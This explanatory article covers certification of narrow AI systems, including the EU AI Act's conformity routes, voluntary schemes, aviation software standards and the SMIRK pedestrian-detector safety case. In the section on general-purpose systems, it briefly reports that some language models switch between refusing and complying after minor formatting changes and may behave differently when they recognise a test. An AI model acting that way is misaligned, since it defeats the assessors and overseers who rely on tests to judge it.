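# Ethics and Safety Certification for Narrow AI Systems

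## What a certificate says, and which ones exist for AI

Certification is a formal statement, normally by an outside body, that something meets specified requirements. Governments and companies have long certified lifts, medical devices and electricians, and have recently begun to certify artificial intelligence and the people who build it. Many of these AI systems are classifiers, programs whose one job is to assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories, usually with a score. A classifier might sort job applications by whether they should go to the recruiter, or mammograms by whether they need a second look.

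A company might sell a hiring classifier that scores CVs and forwards the highest-scoring ones to a recruiter, and advertise it on its web page with an "ethical AI" badge. An employer might think the badge means that somebody tested the classifier and found that it treats men and women alike. The seller might mean that the company has an ethics policy, that its engineers passed a course, or that a consultant read the documentation and approved of it. "Ethical AI" could describe any of these claims, though each is about something different and rests on different evidence.

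Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, describe what such badges do to a market. When careful and careless products are marketed in the same language, buyers who cannot tell them apart discount both, so the careful firm never recovers what it spent on care. (The economist George Akerlof called this a "market for lemons", after bad used cars.) They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73% expected companies with stronger responsible-AI practices to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good. The sample is small, and the paper argues for independent certification. Still, the employer in the example also cannot tell careful products from careless ones, and can only solve this by finding out what the badge is based on.

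### The parts of a scheme

If a certificate is backed by anything, it is backed by a scheme, which is the set of rules for one certification. A scheme starts with a requirement, for instance that a hiring classifier must find at least 80% of the suitable applicants in a pool. It also needs a test, such as running the classifier on a thousand applications that experienced recruiters have already judged. An assessor runs the test or inspects the records and decides whether the product passes.

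An accreditation body, in turn, checks whether the assessor is competent and independent enough for the work. The Dutch Accreditation Council, for example, accredited the testing company DEKRA to certify biometric AI, which recognises or sorts people by face, voice or body. The buyer sees only the certification mark, which is a logo or a line in a register.

The last part of a certificate is its expiry date and the grounds for withdrawing it early. Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, a certificate from an outside assessor lasts at most four or five years, depending on the kind of system, and the assessor can extend it. If the system stops meeting the requirements and the maker doesn't fix the problem, the assessor can suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate. The maker can appeal that decision.

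One weak part undermines the whole certification scheme. If the only requirement is that the system "shall be fair", the assessor has to decide what counts as fair during the assessment. If a hiring system is tested on applications from nurses, a pass has little relevance to an employer who hires welders. International guidance on designing certification schemes for AI is not yet final, so the schemes now on sale predate it. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), the German edition of a draft on this subject, was open for comments until 3 November 2026.

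Conformity assessment is the process of checking a product, organisation or person against requirements. The maker, a customer or an independent body can carry it out. The maker knows the product best but profits from a pass. A customer can assess the product before buying it, but may not look into every kind of error equally. An employer testing a hiring classifier, for example, has more reason to find out whether it picks good staff than how many good applicants it turns away, because the employer never hires those applicants. An independent body has no product to sell, though the maker usually pays its fee. "Certification" in the full sense normally means assessment by an independent body, but many AI labels are based on assessment by the maker or a customer.

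### A system, a process, an organisation or a person

Schemes also differ in what they certify. A system certificate covers the program itself and how it performs. A process certificate covers how a firm built it, including whether the developers recorded where the training data came from and whether anyone reviewed the design. An organisation certificate covers how a company runs its AI work in general. It is usually based on a management-system standard, which covers how an organisation runs its processes rather than how a product performs. ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known such standard for AI. A personal certificate shows that somebody passed an exam or assessment, as in the professional track of CertifAIEd, a programme of the engineers' association IEEE.

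One company can hold several of these at once. Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body* describes Corsight, a face-recognition firm that has a mark on its program as well as certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 27001, a standard for information security. Only the mark is based on a test of how the program performs. A police force that saw all three logos might wrongly take the two ISO certificates as evidence that the software is accurate.

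The distinction matters because a careful process can produce a poor classifier. Papakonstantinou and colleagues quote the philosopher Stefan Buijsman's complaint that a process-based approach records the steps a developer took "but not what the outcome is of these steps". A disorganised firm can also produce a classifier that works. Process and organisation certificates are evidence about a product only to the extent that good procedure tends to produce good products, and how far that is true of AI is an empirical question.

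### From a score to a decision

To certify the hiring classifier as a system, an assessor has to examine its mistakes, which depend on the threshold someone chose for turning its scores into decisions. With the threshold at 0.5, the program forwards every CV that scores 0.5 or more and rejects the others. In an invented example, an assessor runs the program on 1,000 applications, of which recruiters had judged 200 suitable. The results go into a four-cell table called a confusion matrix.

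| | Suitable (200) | Unsuitable (800) |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier forwards** | 150 true positives | 80 false positives |
| **Classifier rejects** | 50 false negatives | 720 true negatives |

Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is (150 + 720) / 1,000, or 87%. Sensitivity, the share of suitable applicants the program forwards, is 150 / 200, or 75%. Specificity, the share of unsuitable applicants it rejects, is 720 / 800, or 90%.

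Now somebody raises the threshold to 0.7, and the program forwards 100 suitable applicants and 20 unsuitable ones. Accuracy rises to 88%, but sensitivity falls to 50%, so the program now rejects half of the suitable applicants instead of a quarter. A program that rejected everybody would reach 80% accuracy on this pool, because most of the applicants are unsuitable. Under a scheme that required "at least 85% accuracy", both settings would pass and the second would score higher.

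No formula can determine the best threshold for a mammography system, because it depends on how a clinic weighs missed cancers (false negatives) against healthy women called back for more tests (false positives). A certification scheme therefore has to fix the threshold or at least state it. If the threshold changes after the assessment, the certified figures no longer describe the product in use.

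All four cells of the confusion matrix describe outputs, which are what a system returns in a test. Papakonstantinou and colleagues distinguish these from outcomes, which are the effects of the system's use on people. The matrix does not record outcomes such as whether the recruiter reads the forwarded CVs or simply hires from the top of the list, or whether a rejected applicant finds work elsewhere.

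The matrix is possible only because the answers come from a fixed set. A narrow system is an AI system built for one task or a few fixed tasks, so an assessor can write down in advance what goes in, what may come out and which answers count as wrong. A general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, is one that people can use for many tasks its makers did not list in advance, and an assessor cannot draw up a matrix for those tasks. The distinction depends more on the product's purpose than on its technology, so a CV classifier with a large language model inside it can still be a narrow system.

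The terms on the badges come from three fields of study. Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that themselves act on moral considerations. AI ethics is the study of what people ought to do when they build and use AI. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm through malfunction, misuse or the pursuit of unintended aims.

### The EU AI Act

The scheme with the widest reach is the European Union's AI Act, a law in force since August 2024 that sorts AI by risk. It bans some practices, puts heavy requirements on "high-risk" systems, requires transparency about some others and leaves the rest alone. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of high risk, so the classifier with the badge falls into that category.

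A system becomes high-risk in one of two ways. Annex III of the Act lists uses under eight points, with biometrics as point 1 and employment as point 4. Annex I lists older European product laws, including the one on medical devices. An AI system that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product law requires a third-party conformity assessment. Software that reads mammograms is generally high-risk under Annex I.

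The maker of a high-risk system (the "provider" in the Act) has to put it through a conformity assessment before selling it. Who performs the assessment varies. In the table below, a "notified body" is an assessor that a member state has approved for work under European product law.

| Kind of system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and the other uses in Annex III, points 2 to 8 | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
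| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1) | The maker, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law provides for, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The first row is surprising because the maker of a hiring classifier assesses its own product. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the maker follows a procedure called internal control, which involves no notified body. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The maker verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product after sale agree with that documentation.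 Then it signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. National authorities can investigate later, but nobody outside the company has to run the program before an employer buys it.

This is conformity assessment without certification, so an employer who reads the CE mark on a hiring classifier as an outside expert's approval is mistaken. The Commission can change this by bringing points 2 to 8 under notified bodies. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether enough notified bodies exist to do the work.

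The maker of a biometric system may choose self-assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that give whoever meets them a presumption of meeting the matching legal requirement. Common specifications, which the Commission itself can issue, serve as a substitute. If neither exists, a notified body must assess the system. Missing standards therefore push the maker of a face-recognition system towards an outside assessor, while the maker of a hiring classifier still assesses its own system, without an agreed standard to assess it against.

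The product route also has a gap, because some product laws let a manufacturer skip third-party assessment if it has applied harmonised standards throughout. Since its amendment in 2026, the Act has stated explicitly that an AI safety component does not by itself remove that option, provided the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. A system that falls under both annexes follows the product route.

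A system also needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". If the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the maker planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

### Late dates and missing standards

The table shows the revised dates. The rules for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by sixteen and twelve months respectively, on the grounds that standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

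The European Parliament approved this amendment in its final vote on 16 June 2026, by 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* (2026) press release. The Council followed on 29 June, according to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) file, and the two institutions signed the text on 8 July. The Regulation is dated 8 July and was published on 24 July in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, gives the adoption date as 29 May 2026, which cannot be right because Parliament had not yet held its final vote.

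Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU mainly gave itself more time. She has a point about the dates, since the delay alone doesn't change what a maker must eventually show. But the amendment also makes clear that a maker who lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the deadline may keep selling further units without additional certification, as long as the design stays the same. A hiring classifier first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale without any conformity assessment until its maker significantly changes it.

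According to the Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission requests a standard, a European standards organisation writes it, and the Commission reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. The presumption takes effect only after publication. For the AI Act, the Commission asked two such organisations, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and the extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament timeline.

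EN 18286 was the first of these standards to be published. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. It took legal effect later, when the Official Journal listed its reference. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates that listing to 14 October 2026, which is why some accounts call it an October standard. The other standards were still in development that month.

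EN 18286 covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. It is built around Article 17 of the Act, which sets out what a provider's quality system must contain. The slides of BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) compare Article 17 with two older standards. Article 17 requires design, verification and validation for each AI system. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for processes and includes controls an organisation can select from. ISO 9001, the general quality standard, treats AI like any other product.

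A company that follows EN 18286 is presumed to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for its quality system. The presumption doesn't cover its classifier's accuracy, training data or treatment of different groups. The Act has requirements on all of these, but as of late 2026 no harmonised standard specifies how to test them. There is also no European figure for how many false negatives are too many.

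### Voluntary schemes

Private companies now certify AI systems. One of them, the inspection company TÜV AUSTRIA, does so under a scheme called TRUSTED AI. It developed the scheme with a software research centre in Hagenberg and the Johannes Kepler University in Linz, and the three own a joint venture, TRUSTIFAI. According to the company's press release, APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), assessors look at technical performance figures, robustness, reliability, secure software development, data protection and responsible use. They mainly check whether there is evidence that the system meets the quality its defined area of application requires.

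That last condition is the scheme's most useful feature. A pass applies to an operating domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. For the hiring classifier, that might be applications in German for office jobs at large firms. An employer hiring welders in Portugal could see from a properly worded certificate that it doesn't cover their use.

TRUSTIFAI's managing director, Michael Weberberger, says in the release that trust in AI comes from verifiable evidence and not from self-assessment. His company has a commercial interest in that view. The same release offers customers everything from a first review and a gap analysis, which finds where a product falls short of the requirements, to independent certification by TÜV AUSTRIA. TÜV AUSTRIA therefore part-owns the firm that helps customers prepare for its certification. Whatever its value as evidence, a TRUSTED AI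 certificate carries no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because only harmonised standards do.

The British standards body BSI launched a set of AI assurance schemes in October 2026. They cover high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and risk management for products (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). The schemes differ in what they inspect. For biometrics, BSI acts as an accredited assessor under the AI Act. Its *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* page describes a review of technical documentation, quality management and supporting evidence, so the work is largely done on paper. BSI also has a service called AI Performance, which tests algorithms and datasets.

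The mark on Corsight's face recognition shows what a performance review can include. BSI tested the system on controlled datasets and degraded data, checked it for bias, and examined how the company governs the product over its life. A pass meant that an outsider had verified the company's performance claims. This is useful because makers often base their own figures on data that favours their product. Verification is narrower than approval, though, because a maker can pass by claiming little, as long as the claim is true.

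BSI announced that its accreditation covers systems that identify people remotely, sort them by physical or behavioural traits, or recognise emotions. A system certificate does not establish that a particular use is lawful. For example, the AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, whether or not the system is certified.

Germany has a different BSI, the Federal Office for Information Security. usd's *A5* (2026) reports that the office published a draft framework for auditing AI in July 2026 and took comments until the end of August. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) announced a voluntary German quality standard, with an online testing portal, for systems below the high-risk threshold, which the AI Act leaves mostly unregulated.

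### Connecticut's pilot

The United States has no federal scheme of this kind, and states and cities have taken different approaches. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software. Connecticut is trying something closer to a certification market. In May 2026 its governor signed Senate Bill 5, a broad AI law. Section 33 directs the state's Department of Consumer Protection to run a pilot programme on independent verification, according to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The auditing firm BABL AI says the pilot will start on 1 July 2027.

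The assessors are private groups called independent verification organisations. Fathom, which promotes the model, describes a voluntary framework in which these experts check whether AI products meet safety standards set by the state. The state approves the assessors, up to five of them according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Fathom's description is a better guide than that site's, which calls the pilot a checkpoint before products reach the market. A checkpoint would be compulsory in effect, whereas a voluntary pilot leaves companies free to sell without taking part.

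Nemko Digital's *Connecticut AI bill advances with a stronger compliance mandate*, written by a testing company while the bill was still pending, mentions disclosures, safeguards and governance controls as things the verifiers would inspect. It compares the arrangement to European conformity assessment. Both can involve an outside assessor, but the comparison doesn't hold for the hiring classifier, because its maker doesn't need one in Europe. In Connecticut, that maker has separate duties under the same law. Those duties phase in by October 2027, whether or not the maker uses a verifier.

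## The case that narrow systems are the easiest to certify

Safety engineers have a practical reason to prefer narrow systems as candidates for certification. An assessor has to know what would count as a fail, and this is easier to write down for a product with one job. In premises, the argument runs:

1. An assessor can pass or fail a system only against a stated function, an operating domain, a definition of failure and a tolerable failure rate.
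2. The maker of a narrow system can supply all four.
3. The maker of a general-purpose system cannot, because nobody can list in advance what people will do with it.
4. Certification therefore suits narrow systems best.

The hiring classifier shows why the first premise includes so many requirements. If the seller doesn't state whether the program rejects applicants or only ranks them, the assessor can't tell how a low score affects an applicant. Without an operating domain, an assessor could accept a test on nurses' applications as evidence that the program works on welders'. Without a definition of failure, the assessor can't classify the rejection of an applicant whom half the recruiters liked as correct or incorrect. And if nobody has set a tolerable failure rate, an assessor who finds that the program misses a quarter of suitable applicants has no grounds for failing it.

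Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a two-step certification procedure. A public authority first fixes an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. An assessor then measures whether the system stays below that limit. The steps are separate because the first is a value judgement. Levy and Perl complain that no major AI framework in Europe, China or the United States specifies an acceptable probability of failure.

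The argument also assumes that a system will meet a finite set of hazards, that engineers can identify them beforehand, and that the set won't change during the system's life. Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018) point out in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that certifiers often make these assumptions, but doubt all of them for robots that decide for themselves what to do. A classifier with fixed inputs and outputs fits these assumptions better. Even then, they stress, certification is a legal judgement that a system is "safe enough", which is weaker than a guarantee that it is safe.

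### How aviation does it

Aviation is the usual model for this kind of certification. Under a guideline called ARP 4754, engineers assess what would happen to the aircraft if a given function failed, and set an acceptable probability of failure based on how critical the function is. For a safety-critical function such as flight control, Levy and Perl give the limit as one failure in a billion working hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous operation. A reading light is allowed to fail far more often because its failure endangers nobody.

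The software then has to meet DO-178, whose current edition, DO-178C, dates from 2011. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes how it works. Software falls into one of five levels, from A, where a failure could cause a catastrophic accident, down to E. At level A, developers must trace every system requirement through two layers of software requirements to the source code and the tests. They must also trace each piece of code back to the requirement it serves. If a programmer has added a routine that no requirement calls for, the assessor records a fault, even if the routine works perfectly.

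The evidence has to hold up under review by someone other than the person who produced it. Each document has to demonstrate the property the developer cites it for, under the conditions in which the claim applies.

According to Levy and Perl, no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. But "failure" here excludes cases where software correctly follows bad requirements, as it did in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to readings from a single faulty sensor. Tracing code to requirements can't catch mistakes in the requirements themselves.

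The one-in-a-billion figure also applies to the aircraft's function, not to the code. DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software. It requires stricter development and checking where a failure would do more harm, so aviation's approval of software rests largely on evidence about a process. Aviation therefore supports the first three preconditions more directly than the fourth. A company that promised to certify its classifier "like aircraft software" would be promising very careful work, which is worth having, but not a measured error rate.

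### Where learned software breaks the method

The tracing method assumes that people wrote the code from the requirements, but nobody can write down in code what a pedestrian looks like. To build a program that recognises pedestrians, developers instead collect thousands of labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numerical weights until the program's answers match the labels. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as replacing detailed specifications with representative data sets. The developers could not tell an assessor which requirement a given weight serves.

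Zietsman quotes a report for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". He adds that AI systems can return different outputs for the same input. That is true of chatbots that pick their words partly at random, but an ordinary classifier with fixed weights gives the same CV the same score every time. For most narrow systems, then, the assessor can still repeat a test and get the same result, but can no longer trace each requirement to the code that implements it.

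Aviation's standards bodies are working on a replacement, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, with a target date of December 2026. According to Zietsman, developers would have to show that they have described the operating domain completely, whereas DO-178C asks for complete requirements. They would also trace the data and the model instead of the code, and state statistical limits on performance. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on chips for running such models, describes a W-shaped development cycle in which developers first design and validate the model, then implement it and verify it on the hardware that will fly.

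Regulators have also begun with the simpler techniques. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act. The trade site Unmanned Airspace reports that they cover systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data, and that EASA will later extend them to generative AI and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains. EASA is sorting systems by technique rather than breadth of use, but the order is what we would expect from the safety engineers' argument, since most general-purpose systems are generative.

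### Safety cases and the AMLAS method

A maker who can't trace a model line by line can still argue for its safety with a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. For a pedestrian detector, the main claim might be that it recognises pedestrians well enough on a certain kind of road. The argument divides this into smaller claims, for instance that the training images resemble that kind of road and that the model meets its performance limits on images it has never processed. Each smaller claim is supported by evidence, such as a test report. Regulations and standards for nuclear power, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases.

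The safety case also lists its assumptions, and it is valid only while they hold. This makes it more informative than a bare pass, because an assessor can challenge a particular step. The assessor also has to do more work, because a persuasive case can be written for an unsafe product.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, adapts safety cases to machine learning. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published the first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Each of its six stages produces one part of the safety argument. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six stages to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system they built for a driving simulator. They did this independently of the York team and published everything, including the data.

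The car must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team identified two hazards. The detector could miss a pedestrian, though the driver may still brake, or the car could brake unnecessarily, which the driver can't counteract. They then chose a very small operating domain. The car drives at no more than 70 km/h on a single-lane country road through green fields, on a clear day with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed.

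The team then translated "if and only if" into numerical requirements that apply once a collision is less than four seconds away. The detector must find at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres and miss at most 7% within 50 metres. False detections may occur in at most 0.1% of images. Other limits cover speed, position and consecutive misses.

The team took the 93% from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked in simulation that it suited SMIRK. They did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries. Paterson and colleagues sketch how this could be done, using a stop sign detector as their example. They start from how many signs a careful, competent human driver would miss per 1,000 miles, and use the number of signs on the route to work out how often the car may miss any one of them. Because the camera captures many frames of each sign, they can then set a requirement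 per frame, which in their illustration is correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres. They still list how to choose precise safety metrics as an open question.

AMLAS requires data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Borg and colleagues simulated 4,928 scenes with eight human figures, varying the speed, angle and distance, and 100 scenes with plain shapes such as cones and cubes. They used different figures for training, internal tests and final verification, so that the model couldn't pass by memorising a figure.

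The team trained a standard image-recognition model and set its threshold on held-back training data. On the internal test, the model gave false detections in 0.42% of images, four times the limit, mostly by mistaking cones and spheres for people. Adding a second program, which the team calls a safety cage and which rejects images that differ too much from the training data, reduced the rate to 0.012%.

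**Verification.** Engineers who had played no part in building the model tested it on 208,884 new images. With the safety cage on, it met every limit:

| Requirement | Limit | Model alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

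The cage removed most of the false alarms, but it also made the system miss about eighteen times as many pedestrians at close range. The verification images showed a businesswoman, a boy and a male construction worker. In the published counts, the construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses. All of these occurred within 50 metres, where he appears in roughly 30,700 images, so his miss rate at that range is about 8%, which is over the limit. The system passed because the limit applied to the average over all three figures.

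In the final stage, deployment, the team put the detector into the simulated car and ran 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen to cover every pairing of conditions such as distance and speed. The car braked as soon as it could in all 25, but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of those, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car, travelling at 16 metres per second, barely slowed. Borg and colleagues counted these runs as successes for the detector because they were testing whether the car would brake, though a buyer might define success differently.

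SMIRK does support the second premise. Its makers stated a function, a domain, a definition of failure and a tolerable rate, and outsiders can check the published result closely enough to find the construction worker. The system's narrowness made this work possible, but the work was still substantial. It took a two-year project and 34 pieces of documentation to cover one pedestrian on an empty road in a simulator, which the team says is the only place anyone should use the system.

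### What generality adds

A general-purpose system lacks the first precondition, a stated function, and the others depend on it. If a chatbot both drafts wills and explains drug dosages, each use has its own errors and its own tolerable error rate. Levy and Perl argue that a finite test set can't guarantee how a neural network will behave across unbounded conditions of use. They cite experiments in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20% after minor formatting changes. Some general models may also recognise a test and behave differently than in ordinary use. Paterson and colleagues confine the York method mainly to traditional components such as image classifiers and exclude large language models, so it does not address this problem.

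The third premise is still too strong, because a product built on a general-purpose model can be narrow, like the CV classifier with a language model inside. An assessor can test such a product, but can't transfer the result to the underlying model or to other products built on it. The argument therefore favours certifying a product for a particular use, whatever technology it contains, and counts against certifying general models themselves.

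Narrow systems are not necessarily the ones that most need certification. A regulator who certified only what is easy to certify would leave out the robots that Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) consider in *Embodied AI*, which perceive and act in a widening range of places, such as homes and hospitals. Perlo and colleagues conclude that high autonomy and continuous learning strain existing methods of safety testing, but they still call for mandatory testing and certification because these robots can injure people.

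### Practice for harder systems

Another argument for starting with narrow systems is that it builds skills and institutions. Assessors will eventually have to evaluate general-purpose systems, and they must first learn how to audit a model. Certifying classifiers would give them experience with test data, with makers who dispute the findings, and with withdrawing a certificate from a paying customer. Governments could set up registers and accreditation bodies while the stakes are lower.

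Older industries offer some support for this. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a UK government blog series, draws on aviation, healthcare, cybersecurity and sustainability labels. It recommends monitoring continually and adding and refining measures over time, which requires a scheme to be in operation already. DO-178 developed in this way, and its current edition came nineteen years after the 1992 edition.

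The reply is that assessors learn the wrong lessons from practice on narrow systems. After years of working with fixed categories and held-out test sets, they may come to believe that a good score on a large test shows that a system is safe. They would then assemble a bigger test for a general model and issue a certificate, which the public would trust because the same body had been right about systems that read mammograms. This would be worse than no certificate, since people tend to take fewer precautions with a product they think has been checked.

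Aviation's assessors were about as well trained as any in the world, but their central technique failed when software began to learn from data. The bodies now drafting ED-324 are still building on DO-178C, and they have kept much of its discipline while changing what developers must trace. This suggests that habits such as independent review carry over to a new kind of system, but that the tests themselves may not. Adapting can also be slow. By Zietsman's account, aviation has been working on guidance for AI for five years. Certifying narrow systems seems worthwhile for the institutions it creates, provided that nobody treats experience certifying classifiers as a qualification to approve general models.

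### Narrow by design, broad in use

Customers decide where they use a narrow system, but the safety engineers argue as if its operating domain were a fixed property of the product. An employer can run welders' applications through a classifier that an assessor tested on office jobs, and it will score them without any warning. Fisher and colleagues write that if people apply a system in a way its designer did not anticipate, the safety analysis is likely to "break down completely". A narrow system used outside the domain it was assessed for therefore has no more of a safety case than a chatbot.

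Engineers can build part of the answer into the product. Fisher and colleagues propose that an autonomous system should carry a model of its own certified limits and detect when it is about to leave them. SMIRK's safety cage is a modest version of this, and it shows how hard this is to do. The cage could detect nightfall or heavy fog when Borg and colleagues gave it whole images, but it could not detect a cone in the road. Giving it only the area around the object let it reject cones, but made it so unreliable at close range that they switched it off for anything nearer than 10 metres. It also misclassified a construction worker as an anomaly, although the stated domain included construction workers.

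A hiring classifier could easily check that an application is in German and names an office job. It would have more trouble detecting that the employer has started using its scores to decide which employees to dismiss, because the files would look much the same.

Even a system that stays inside its domain can pose a hazard that nobody listed. Paterson and colleagues describe a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, in clinical use and in trials, whose developers had followed AMLAS. The tool could correctly classify a tissue sample as cancerous but mark too little of the diseased area on the image. The original analysis had not included this hazard, so the developers had to revisit the analysis after deployment. Such revisions are part of the wider problem of keeping a certificate accurate over time.

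Despite these objections, narrow systems still have an advantage over general-purpose ones. When a certificate states an operating domain, an employer, a court or a journalist can at least establish that somebody used the system outside it, which is impossible for a product with no stated domain. But the second premise, that a narrow system has an operating domain, holds only if somebody keeps the system within it. Airlines do this with licensed pilots, approved maintenance and rules about where and when an aircraft may fly, whereas recruiters need no licence to use hiring software.

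## The case for certifying people and organisations

Aviation regulators certify people and firms as well as aircraft. Assessors have even more reason to examine the people behind a classifier, because people make all the morally significant choices. For the hiring classifier, people decided to build it, chose the past applications it learned from, and set the threshold that determines how many suitable applicants it rejects. They also decided whether a rejected applicant can ask for a human review. On this view, an outsider who wants to know whether the product is ethical should examine those people and their organisation.

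IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency*, part of the CertifAIEd programme, assigns all duties to humans and their organisations. Its expert group considers it premature to assign any to the systems themselves.

A product test also starts too late to cover some of these choices. It can measure the classifier's error rate, but it can't show whether anybody should have built the classifier. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed people who do ethics work at technology companies. Several described a problem for which the right solution was to leave AI out of the feature.

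### Criteria that last

For *AI Certification* (2021), Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues reviewed management research on certification, examined seven AI schemes and proposals, and interviewed representatives of some of the organisations behind them. They argue that technical criteria become outdated quickly. If a scheme requires developers to use a particular dataset because it represents many demographic groups, that requirement will hold them back once a better dataset appears. Aims such as fairness change slowly, and so do the kinds of people and institutions involved. Cihon and colleagues therefore want schemes to emphasise governance criteria of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and to update the technical criteria as the technology changes. Trained developers may also cope with problems that the scheme did not list.

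Cihon and colleagues give another reason to look inside the company, which is that outsiders can't observe some facts about a product. They call these facts "Potemkin attributes", and only somebody with access to the company can check them. For example, an employer could use the hiring classifier for years without learning whether its developers had looked for bias before release.

There is some evidence that certifying organisations works in other fields. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, which found that certified firms were more likely to have environmental practices in place and that firms with those practices performed better. These findings are correlations, and the certificate may partly pick out firms that would have done well anyway, since other cited studies found that firms with higher revenues implemented certified practices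 more fully.

Cihon and colleagues also rated the main types of AI certification for how accurately the certificate describes its holder and how far the criteria advance the scheme's aims.

| Type of certification | Feasibility | Accuracy | Advances the aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system, by its maker | High | Low | Medium |
| AI system, by an outsider | Medium | High | Medium |
| Person, by an outsider | Medium | Low | Low |
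| Organisation, by an outsider | Medium | High | Medium |

The ratings are Cihon and colleagues' own judgements and are not entirely consistent, since the text rates the accuracy of outside system certificates as "medium" and the table rates it as "high". But personal certificates clearly rank last. Cihon and colleagues explain that moral character is hard to test, and that knowledge of methods for fairness or explainability soon goes out of date.

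This counts against the claim that ethics training lasts. If what a developer learns about fairness in 2021 is out of date by 2024, a training requirement goes out of date about as fast as a technical one. The claim still holds if the training teaches developers to notice problems and reason about them, or if they have to retrain regularly, as some lawyers do. One of the courses in the review, an executive programme at Queen's University in Canada, lasted two days.

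### ISO/IEC 42001

In 2021, Cihon and colleagues found no AI scheme that certified how a company manages its processes. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers this. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to direct its AI work. The organisation has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and decide how to address them. It then has to monitor the results, audit itself and correct any failures. It also writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it has chosen from the standard and justifies the choice.

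An outside auditor checks that all this happens. The evidence can include descriptions of models and datasets, impact assessments, fairness evaluations and incident logs, according to *Volume IX · ISO/IEC 42001:2023 · Edition 2026.1* (2026), a guide on a personal website. The guide adds that most organisations lack mature versions of these documents, and that few auditors understand both management systems and AI.

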